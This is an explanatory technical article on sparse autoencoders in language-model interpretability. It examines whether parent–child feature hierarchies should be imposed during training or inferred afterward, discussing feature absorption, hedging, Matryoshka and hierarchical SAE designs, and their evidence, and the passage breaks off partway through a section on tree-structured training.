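# Imposing a feature hierarchy during training versus inferring it afterward from a flat sparse dictionary

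## Sparse dictionaries, parent features and child features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that rewrites the internal activity of a neural network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs to see what a network represents, because many of the directions match something a person can name. Some match a general concept such as "animal" (a parent), and others match a special case of it such as "dog" (a child). A researcher can build this parent–child structure into the training of the dictionary, which gives an imposed hierarchy, or train a flat dictionary, which specifies no relations among its entries, and compute an inferred hierarchy from it afterward. Either way, the resulting tree of concepts may not describe the network. It may instead reflect the text the network reads, in which dogs are always animals, or the method itself, since some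 methods produce a tree from any input.

### From activations to a dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. At the word "dog" in "the dog barked", the vector has to carry the information that later layers will use, including that the word is a noun, that it names an animal, which animal it names, and that the text is in English.

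A single neuron in a language model can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron, in a 512-neuron layer of a small language model, that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and that these directions overlap slightly. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Most concepts are seldom present at the same time (few sentences about dogs also involve HTTP requests and Korean), so the overlap causes little trouble and a network can store more features than it has dimensions.

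A feature here is a property that the network is assumed to represent. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks consist of features in any deep sense or whether features are just a convenient description.

An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure: collect activation vectors while the network reads text, train the SAE to reproduce them, then look at what each entry of the dictionary responds to. The SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $x$,

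$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder (the first equation) multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero and leaves the rest positive. Its output $f(x)$ has one number for each latent (a unit of the SAE), and a latent is active on an input when its number is above zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction, which is its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder (the second equation) multiplies each direction by its latent's number, then adds the results and a constant to get $\hat{x}$, a copy of $x$. For example, the copy of the vector for "dog" might be three times the "animal" direction plus two times the "dog" direction, plus a few other terms.

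Training reduces the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the original and the copy. With more latents than dimensions, minimizing this error alone would allow infinitely many solutions, nearly all of them uninterpretable, so the SAE also needs a sparsity rule. Some SAEs add a penalty to the error, commonly the sum of all latent activations (the L1 penalty), multiplied by a weight that sets the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. TopK SAEs instead keep the $k$ largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero.

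L0, the average number of latents active on an input, can stay low even in a very large dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a series of SAEs on GPT-2 Small. The smallest had 768 latents, an L0 of 35.2 and a mean squared error of 2.72. The largest had 98,304 latents, 128 times as many, but its L0 was only 43.9, and its mean squared error fell to 1.14. The larger dictionary offers a finer choice of latents to activate for each input.

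The equations and training objective of a flat sparse dictionary don't refer to any relation between two latents. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) states this explicitly about standard SAE training. If "animal" and "dog" turn out to be related in a flat dictionary, the relation has to appear in when the two latents fire or where their decoder directions point.

### What makes one feature the parent of another

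Researchers commonly define a child feature as one that logically implies its parent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) require the parent to fire whenever the child does. "Dog" and "cat" are both children of "animal" because each implies it, but "animal" doesn't imply "dog", since the animal could be a horse. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) relax the requirement to "typically implies" and allow a child to have several parents, so their hierarchy is a directed acyclic graph but not necessarily a tree.

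The definition applies to features, and latents may not satisfy it. A parent latent may fail to fire on inputs where a child latent already represents the parent feature, a fault known as feature absorption. A latent may also track a word rather than a concept. For example, a latent that fires on the token "dog" will also fire in "hot dog", where no animal is present.

Implication also counts too many pairs as parent and child. If a feature were always on, every other feature would imply it, so it would count as the parent of all of them. One feature can also imply another just because the two co-occur in a given body of text. If leashes come up only in passages about dogs, then "leash" implies "dog" there, though a leash is not a kind of dog. Parts and wholes raise the same problem. A wagging tail nearly always appears with a dog, but it is a part of the dog, not a type of dog. Researchers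 draw this boundary in different places. Grandien and colleagues count a tennis racket as a child of "tennis" because they consider it a specific aspect of the game, which is a looser relation than that between "dog" and "animal".

Composition is the hardest relation to distinguish from parenthood. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover every figure with six latents, two of which fire at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one fires at a time. Training for sparsity favours the larger dictionary. But "blue square" implies both "blue" and "square", so it passes the test for being a child of each, while a strict tree allows it only one parent.

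Subtracting the colour and the shape from "blue square" leaves nothing, which shows that it is a compound, whereas subtracting from "dog" everything it shares with other animals leaves whatever makes it a dog. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) relies on this idea, which comes from earlier work on the geometry of language models. In that work, the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what sets corgis apart from other dogs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between a comma, which is a kind of punctuation mark, and "red triangle", which merges two unrelated features.

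### Feature splitting

Interest in hierarchy goes back to an observation by Bricken and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same network. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, there were three base64 latents. One fired more on letters, another fired more on digits, and the third fired on strings that decode into ASCII text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more. This replacement of one broad latent by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary is called feature splitting.

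The finer latents marked distinctions that affect the network's predictions. Tokenization would normally merge two single digits in a row into one token, so the token after a lone digit is probably not another digit. The digit latent does lower the probability that another digit comes next.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that networks hold tight clusters of very specific features, and that a small dictionary can only return a blurred version of each cluster. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, go further and take splitting as direct evidence that the network's own representation is hierarchical. Leask and colleagues are more skeptical, since the sparsity rule favors compounds whether or not the network uses them, and some latents in their larger dictionaries resembled several latents of a smaller one at once. The base64 case fits either view, because "digit in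 base64" could be a true child of "base64" or a compound of "base64" and "digit", like "blue square". The ASCII latent is harder to explain as a compound. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues also saw features merge as well as split as the dictionary grew, and described the result as more complex than a tree.

### Where a tree can come from

Suppose an analysis reports "animal" with "dog" and "cat" beneath it. The tree may come from the data, because any text that mentions a dog also mentions an animal. It may come from the network, if the network stores or uses "animal" as something separate from particular animals. Or it may come from the method, if the method would produce some tree regardless of the data and network. These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the data, the network or the method and holds the other two fixed.

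| Source of the tree | Change the text | Change the network, or randomise its weights | Change the SAE or the way of drawing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The tree follows the new text | The tree stays | The tree stays, if the method can register which things occur together |
| Network | The tree stays, as long as the text has dogs and other animals in it | The tree changes, and random weights destroy it | The tree stays, at least in outline |
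| Method | A similar tree appears, even from text without a hierarchy | A similar tree appears, even from random weights | The tree changes |

A feature tree can reflect both the data and the network's own structure. A network trained on ordinary text very likely learned that dogs are animals, so a tree that originates in the data may also exist in the network. The claim about the network is still the stronger one, because a network could have directions for "dog" and "cat" but none for "animal". An "animal" latent would then be the SAE's summary of the two. If the network does have a separate "animal" feature, altering it should change how the network handles both dogs and cats.

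Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that, in many settings, the latents scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as latents from trained models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). But *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that the readable latents from random networks tend to fire on simple things such as a single token, and less on general concepts. This makes sense because even a random network gives the token "dog" the same input vector every time, but nothing places that vector near the one for "cat". So the leaves of a feature tree can reflect the data rather than anything the network learned, though this is less likely for a parent such as "animal".

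Some groupings of child features under a parent also reflect what the network learned. Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, an image model that learned by matching pictures to captions, and found a latent for "pool" whose children were swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. These scenes look nothing alike but share an English word, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on language. This is one example, picked by eye, but it is hard to see how the pictures alone, or the SAE alone, could have produced it.

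In the same study, Grandien and colleagues drew a graph of about 2,100 latents from a TopK dictionary for CLIP, with links based on which latents fire together. They then used the same images and network with a matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which picks latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained, and the graph was empty. This difference points to the method, because the analysis used firing together to link latents, and an MP-SAE makes similar latents less likely to fire together.

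A method can also find structure where there is none. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed either the directions or the firing patterns of SAEs at random values, and these SAEs still got an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores do not measure hierarchy, but they show that a dictionary can look good without having learned much. A claim about hierarchy therefore needs a null comparison, which runs the same analysis where no hierarchy should exist to see how much of one appears anyway.

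### Degrees of imposition

The choice between imposing and inferring is less of a fork than it sounds, because training can push toward a hierarchy gently or hard.

Flat training, at one end of the range, uses only reconstruction error and a sparsity rule. Even this is not neutral, because the sparsity rule influences whether the dictionary learns compound features and whether parent features stay silent when their child features are active.

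A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents. Bussmann and colleagues train each of several nested prefixes of the dictionary (the first $m_1$ latents, the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full set) to reconstruct the input alone, and add the errors together. Because the early latents must reconstruct the input without the later ones, "animal" is more useful among them than "corgi", which comes up less often. General latents therefore tend to come before specific ones. However, no latent has an assigned parent, and Muchane and colleagues still class the result as a flat set.

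The next degree is soft links. The Luo HSAE, designed by Luo and colleagues, trains several SAEs of increasing size together and links most latents to a parent in the next smaller SAE. A small extra penalty pulls the parent's contribution toward the sum of its children's. Training also occasionally replaces a parent's contribution with its children's, at random. It reassigns the links every 5,000 steps and leaves the 20% of candidate children that fit worst without a parent. A child can still fire when its parent does not.

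A hard gate prevents a child feature from firing without its parent. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues sets a child's activation to zero unless its assigned parent is active. The Muchane H-SAE gives each top-level latent its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent fires, so "corgi" cannot be active without "dog".

How much a feature tree shows about the network depends on how strongly training imposed the hierarchy. A common statistic is activation coverage, the share of a child latent's active inputs on which the parent latent is also active. In a flat dictionary, coverage can be low, so a high value is informative, though it may reflect only the data. If a hard gate allows a child to activate only when its parent does, coverage is 100% by construction and provides no evidence about the network. Evidence must then come from properties the gate does not fix, such as whether the assigned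 children make sense under their parents.

A ready-made dictionary may not be flat. Gemma Scope 2 is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists its dictionaries as trained with a Matryoshka loss. Anyone who infers a hierarchy from them starts with latents that training has already pushed into an order from general to specific.

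## The case for imposing a hierarchy: lost parents and nested dictionaries

The main reason to impose a hierarchy during training is that training a flat dictionary can remove parent features. If no latent in the finished dictionary fires on animals in general, no later analysis of firing patterns can place "dog" under "animal". This problem is called feature absorption, and it results from the sparsity rule used in training.

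### How a sparsity rule removes a parent

Suppose a network has a parent feature with direction $f_1$ and a child feature with direction $f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Each feature adds its direction at full strength or not at all, and the child never occurs without the parent. The parent is present on 30% of tokens and the child on 10%. So 10% of tokens have the activation $f_1 + f_2$, 20% have $f_1$ alone, and 70% have neither.

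A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature, with direction $f_1$ for the parent and $f_2$ for the child. The parent latent fires on 30% of tokens and the child latent on 10%, which gives an L0 of 0.4. Another dictionary has a latent with direction $f_1$ that fires only when the parent occurs without the child. Its other latent has the merged direction $f_1 + f_2$ and fires when both are present. These two latents never fire together. They fire on 20% and 10% of tokens, which gives an L0 of 0.3.

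| Dictionary | Parent alone (20% of tokens) | Parent and child (10% of tokens) | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | parent latent | parent latent and child latent | 0.4 | 0 |
| Absorbing | "parent without child" latent | merged latent | 0.3 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, so the choice between them depends only on the sparsity rule, which selects the wrong one, the absorbing dictionary. That dictionary has no latent for "animal". One of its latents represents "animal, but not a dog" and the other represents "dog, which is an animal".

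Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which absorption comes on gradually. They let a number $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption). The parent latent's encoder responds to $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and the child latent's decoder direction is $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both features are present, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child latent at 1, and the decoder returns

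$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

for every value of $\delta$. The L1 penalty, however, depends on the sum of the activations. If $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with the parent alone, that sum averages

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

which is $0.4 - 0.1\,\delta$ with the numbers above. It falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. Training moves by small steps downhill, and here there is no hill between the faithful code and the absorbing one. Holding decoder directions at length 1 doesn't help either. The merged latent then has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and the average comes to 0.34, still less than 0.4.

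A TopK SAE fixes the number of active latents instead of using a sparsity penalty. Using one merged latent where a faithful code needs two leaves room for another feature, which lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

Real features vary in strength, and most child features sometimes occur without their parents. Absorption is weaker under these conditions but still occurs. If the parent's strength varies from token to token, a merged latent cannot match both features at once, so the parent latent still fires weakly to make up the difference. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy cases, the parent latent fired at 0.22 on a token with the child feature, compared with 1.00 on a token without it.

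After absorption, the parent's direction $f_1$ is still part of the merged latent's decoder direction, and Chanin and colleagues suggest that the resulting mismatch between encoder and decoder might be a way to recover hierarchies after training. But the parent's firing pattern is lost: in the example, activation coverage between the two latents is 0%, even though the parent feature is present on 100% of the child's tokens.

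### The first-letter test

Measuring absorption in a real model requires knowing, for every token, whether the parent feature should be present. Spelling is one of the few concepts clear enough for this, since people can disagree about something like what counts as an animal. Chanin and colleagues used "starts with S" as a parent and individual words such as "short" as its children. They showed a language model a few words with their first letters, then a new word, and recorded the activation vector at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that weighs all the numbers in the vector. They used these probes as the standard for what the vectors contain.

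Their best-documented case comes from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In an SAE for that layer with about 16,000 latents, one latent looks like a clean detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its firings are correct with how many S-words it detects, is 0.81 out of 1. However, it does not fire on "short", and a latent for variants of that word fires instead.

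The "short" latent points only slightly toward "starts with S". The cosine similarity between its direction and the probe's (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles) is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the vector. Switching it off affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So merged latents like the one in the arithmetic occur in practice. The experiment also shows that the network uses the lost parent, which is therefore more than a regularity in the text, because the model relied on the "starts with S" component to name the letter.

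To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues first find the latents that together detect a letter, adding latents one at a time as long as each addition raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This avoids counting harmless splits as absorption. For example, if a dictionary has separate latents for words starting with small "l" and capital "L", both are included in the detector. They then collect the words for which the probe gives the right letter but none of the detector's latents activate. For each of these words, they estimate how much switching off each latent changes the model's score for the correct letter relative to its average score for the wrong ones. A word counts as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words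 divided by the number the probe gets right.

They applied the metric to hundreds of dictionaries, and every one showed absorption. These included the Gemma Scope dictionaries, Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and their own SAEs for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. Wider and sparser dictionaries absorbed more, as expected if sparsity is the cause. Less sparse dictionaries, which have a higher L0, absorbed less and their letter latents caught most words, but those latents also fired on many wrong ones. At low L0, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. The best L0 also varied by letter, with rare letters such as "z" doing best at the lowest values and others at around 30 to 50, so no single setting suits every parent. None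 of the Gemma Scope dictionaries matched the linear probes.

Chanin and colleagues regard their absorption rates as conservative because the metric ignores cases where several latents share the absorption or where the parent latent only weakens. The metric also stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that layer the model has already moved the spelling information to another token, and switching off latents at the word itself has little effect. But first letters are unusual parents, because their children are single words and SAEs readily devote latents to single words. The rate for "animal" and "dog" could well be different, and computing it this way would require an agreed list of which tokens are animals.

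### Nested dictionaries

If absorption happens because the parent's work is free for the child to take over, one remedy is to give the parent work that the child cannot do. The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues does this with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of prefix sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the copy of $x$ made from the first $m$ latents alone. The last term is a standard addition that discourages latents from falling permanently silent.

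In the 30% and 10% example, suppose the smallest prefix contains only the parent latent. Under absorption, this latent is silent on tokens with both features, so the prefix reconstructs nothing on a tenth of tokens. The squared error on those tokens is 2, or 0.2 averaged over all tokens. A faithful parent latent reconstructs $f_1$ and misses only $f_2$, for an average error of 0.1. Absorption added no error under the flat loss, but with the extra terms it adds 0.1, and only a very heavy sparsity penalty would outweigh that.

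Bussmann and colleagues followed one parent feature through dictionaries of different sizes for a small model trained on children's stories. In a flat dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a flat dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had a latent of its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had specialized latents for the names and kept the general one intact.

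They then trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and five prefixes, the smallest containing 2,048 latents. They compared these with existing SAEs of six other types, trained on the same data in the same order. One of these was BatchTopK, a flat SAE that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary by token. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Nearly all its quality scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, whereas those of the flat types often fell.

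The first-letter test is the best evidence for imposing a hierarchy, because the probe provides an independent check. Without it, parent features that appeared only after a change of method would ordinarily look like a product of the new method. By the probe's standard, the parents were in the activations all along and the flat SAE had lost them, so the artifact was the gaps in the flat dictionary.

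The Matryoshka loss relies on general features contributing more to reconstruction than specific ones. A general but rare concept, such as a family of minerals, could easily end up later in the ordering than a common special case of something else. The loss also does nothing to separate a parent and child in the same block. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every prefix contains both, so absorption again carries no penalty. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the prefix lengths at random for each batch, which removes the fixed blocks, but found that fixed lengths scored slightly better.

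Another weakness is instability. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss keeps early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same useful ones will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level. If the order changes from run to run, it is unlikely to reflect the network's own structure.

### Feature hedging

The more serious objection is that a prefix is a small dictionary, and small dictionaries can mix correlated features together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE does this when it has too few latents for the features.

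Suppose the dictionary in the same example has a single latent and, for simplicity, no constant terms. A latent that points exactly along $f_1$ misses the child on a tenth of tokens, for an average error of 0.1. Tilting the latent toward $f_2$ raises the error slightly when the parent is alone and lowers it considerably when both are present. The error is lowest, at 0.059, when the latent contains 0.41 parts of $f_2$ to one part of $f_1$. The tilted latent still fires on the same 30% of tokens, so L0 doesn't change. For a parent present on 25% of inputs, with its child on a fifth of those, the same calculation gives 0.24 parts. When Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a one-latent SAE on such inputs, the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's.

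Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so making an SAE narrower to prevent absorption brings on hedging. Absorption comes from the sparsity rule and requires a parent and a child feature, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and requires only that two features be correlated. If the correlation is negative, the latent takes on a negative amount of the missing feature.

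In the one-latent prefix, an absorbing parent latent gives a loss of 0.2, a faithful one 0.1 and a hedging one 0.059. The Matryoshka loss penalizes absorption, as intended, but it favors hedging over faithfulness. Reconstruction from the full dictionary discourages hedging, because a tilted parent latent adds some of the child's direction to tokens without the child. Training settles on a compromise between these two pressures.

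To measure how much hedging occurs in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training the original SAE on the same text without adding latents. If an old latent had included part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, minus their movement along random directions. In one case, the new latent fired on links to stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use. Since "rel" also introduces other kinds of link, this looks like a parent latent losing part of a child feature.

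On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, and it didn't reach zero even at 65,536, the largest size tested. The smallest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs has 2,048 latents, which puts it in the range where hedging was far higher.

A general-looking latent in an early prefix may blend separate concepts only because the prefix has too few latents to represent each one. For example, dogs and leashes often occur together. If a prefix has only one latent for both, that latent would tend to cover some of each. It could then be mistaken for a parent of the later "dog" and "leash" latents, even if the network has no feature that unites the two. Imposing a hierarchy can therefore lose fewer parents than flat training but still produce false ones.

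The proposed repair is to weight the prefixes. A balance Matryoshka SAE multiplies the loss of each prefix by a coefficient $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}_m \right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal{S}_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents and $\lambda$ its weight. With every coefficient at 1 this is the ordinary Matryoshka loss, and with all but the last at 0 it is a flat SAE. In between, the two faults partly cancel, since hedging adds some of the child to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some.

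Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tested this on Gemma 2 2B with prefixes from 128 to 32,768 latents, training ten SAEs at each setting. They gave the full dictionary a weight of 1 and each smaller prefix a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of 0.32, beat both the flat and the ordinary Matryoshka SAE at isolating single concepts, avoiding splits and letting a few latents replace a probe, while absorption remained low. However, higher fractions did better on a test of removing a misleading concept, such as gender from a classifier of professions. That test should measure much the same thing as the test of isolating concepts, and Chanin and colleagues cannot fully explain the discrepancy.

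The repair is only partial because a single coefficient per prefix cannot suit every parent. The right balance depends on how often a parent appears with each of its children, which varies between parents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suggest learning a coefficient for each latent but leave this to future work.

### Nested sparsity levels

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the Matryoshka name for a different kind of nesting. Their SAE always has the whole dictionary at its disposal, and what they nest is the number of latents that may fire. For each input the encoder computes all activations once. The SAE then makes one copy from the few largest activations, another from the largest twice as many, and so on in powers of two. The loss adds up the errors:

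$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ uses the $k_i$ largest activations and $\alpha_i$ sets the weight of that level. Either all levels count equally, or the sparser ones count more. The latents in a small selection always belong to the larger ones as well. After training, a user can pick any level or drop the limit altogether.

The assumption is that the strongest few activations on an input carry its coarse content and the weaker ones its detail. A latent's place in the hierarchy therefore depends on its rank on each input. It may rank first on one picture and fiftieth on the next, whereas its place in a prefix is fixed.

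For the image model CLIP, the method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than ordinary SAEs. With more weight on the sparser levels, it set 83% of activations to zero and left 0.7% of the variance unexplained. A TopK SAE with 256 active latents reached 90% zeros and left 1.1% unexplained, and the better of two SAEs with an L1 penalty had 65% zeros and left 0.4%. In a dictionary of several thousand latents, though, 83% zeros leaves at least 700 latents active per image, far more than a handful of readable concepts.

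None of the metrics that Zaigrajew and colleagues list measures absorption, and there is reason to doubt that this nesting prevents it. Suppose a token has activation $f_1 + f_2$ and a sparse level can use only one more latent. A merged latent would reconstruct the activation perfectly, while a faithful parent latent would leave out the child. By this reasoning, absorption lowers reconstruction error at the sparsest levels and makes no difference to it at the dense levels.

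The idea may work better against hedging. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a toy model in which an SAE that combined a low-L0 loss with a high-L0 loss recovered the true features once the two losses were properly balanced. Its proposed explanation is that the high-L0 loss discourages hedging while the low-L0 loss rules out a different degenerate solution. Whether this carries over to many levels and a real network is an open question.

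### Picking latents one at a time

The matching-pursuit SAE changes the encoder and leaves the reconstruction error as it is. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) bases the design on a claim about geometry called conditional orthogonality. If $D_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $\ell(i)$ its level in the hierarchy, the condition is

$$D_i^{\top} D_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j).$$

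Directions on different levels are at right angles, but directions on the same level can overlap by any amount. The directions for "dog" and "cat" can be similar, for example, but neither overlaps with the direction for "animal". In the usual picture of superposition, by contrast, every pair of directions is nearly at right angles.

Heavy overlap between siblings is hard for an ordinary encoder to handle, because it computes all activations from the input at once. If the input is three times "animal" plus two times "dog", and "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, then the input has an inner product of 3 with "animal", 2 with "dog" and 1 with "cat". "Cat" therefore fires unless a threshold suppresses it, even though no cat is present.

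Matching pursuit avoids this by subtracting as it goes:

1. The encoder compares the input with every direction and picks the one with the largest inner product. Here that is "animal", at 3.
2. It adds three times "animal" to the copy and subtracts the same amount from the input. Two times "dog" is left over.
3. It compares this remainder with every direction again, picks "dog" at 2, and subtracts. Nothing is left, so "cat" gets nothing.

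Real activations usually leave a remainder, and the encoder continues for a fixed number of steps. *From Flat to Hierarchical* proves that after each step the remainder is exactly at right angles to the direction just picked, and reports that in practice it is nearly at right angles to all the earlier ones too. Because each step can only reduce the error, a user can run fewer or more steps without retraining.

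The encoder selects latents in order of strength, which can differ from their order of generality. In an activation of one part "animal" and two parts "dog", it would pick "dog" first. The selection rule also doesn't exclude absorption. If training puts a merged direction of length 1 into the dictionary, its inner product with $f_1 + f_2$ is 1.41, against 1 for either pure direction, so the encoder picks the merged latent and finishes in one step. The design does tolerate overlapping siblings, but the value of this depends on whether networks arrange their concepts this way.

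All three remedies produce an order, but an order isn't enough to identify a latent's parent. In a Matryoshka dictionary, "corgi" may come after "dog", but it also comes after "comma" and thousands of other unrelated latents. Rank on an input and order of selection have the same limitation. To place "corgi" under "dog", a researcher still has to compute the link from the trained dictionary or build it into the training.

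## Training with an explicit tree

The idea of building a tree into a sparse dictionary is older than its use on language models. In *Proximal Methods for Sparse Hierarchical Dictionary Learning* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2010), the dictionary describes small patches of photographs, and each of its entries has a fixed place in a tree. An entry can contribute to a patch only if all its ancestors contribute too, so switching off a parent switches off its descendants. A penalty on the list of coefficients $\alpha$, which Zhao and colleagues had introduced in 2009, produces this effect:

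$$\Omega(\alpha) = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} w_g \,\lVert \alpha_{|g} \rVert$$

Each group $g$ consists of one entry and all its descendants, $\alpha_{|g}$ keeps that group's coefficients and sets the others to zero, and $w_g$ is a positive weight. Suppose a tree has only "animal" and, below it, "dog", with weights of 1 and the Euclidean norm. If each active entry has strength 1, the penalty is 1 for "animal" alone, 2 for "dog" alone, and about 2.41 for both together. Activating the parent therefore adds 1 to the penalty when the child is inactive but only 0.41 when the child is already active, whereas the L1 penalty of a flat dictionary adds 1 in both cases. A merged entry of length 1 in the place of "dog" would have to fire at 1.41 and would have a penalty of 2.83, so absorption no longer lowers the penalty in this example.

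The user of this method supplies the tree, and the learned entries adapt to match it. A longer account, *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2010), presents this as an advantage. It is one for repairing photographs, but it is a problem for finding out how a network organizes its concepts, because entries that adapt to the tree they are given can't show that it was the right one. Jenatton and colleagues also point out that the parent rule has an exception when coefficients cannot be negative, as in most SAEs. A parent whose best value would be below zero then stays at zero even when its child is active.

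Some properties of a dictionary with a built-in tree would hold for any network and any text, so only properties that could have turned out differently after training can be evidence about the network.

### A small dictionary inside each latent

In the Muchane H-SAE, the top level is an ordinary TopK SAE, and the small SAE inside each of its latents supplies the difference between parent and child. An activation vector $x$ passes through in four steps:

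1. The top-level encoder computes all its activations and keeps the 32 largest.
2. For each of these 32 latents, a matrix compresses $x$ to 4 or 8 numbers.
3. The latent's own SAE reads these numbers and keeps only the strongest of its 16 or 64 sublatents.
4. A second matrix expands the result to full size, and the model adds up the contributions of the 32 latents and their sublatents.

As a formula,

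$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } 32} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}_1^{\,j}\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x\big) \Big),$$

where $z_j$ is the activation of top-level latent $j$, $d_j$ is its decoder direction, the two $\Pi_j$ are its matrices, and the subscript 1 means that one sublatent survives. (The published pseudocode leaves out this last restriction.)

Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected on Wikipedia articles in many languages. In one version, about 16,000 top-level latents have 16 sublatents each, or roughly 260,000 sublatents in total. The sublatents add little computation because only 32 of the small SAEs run on any given input.

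The main part of the loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + 0.1\, \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{top}} \rVert^2,$$

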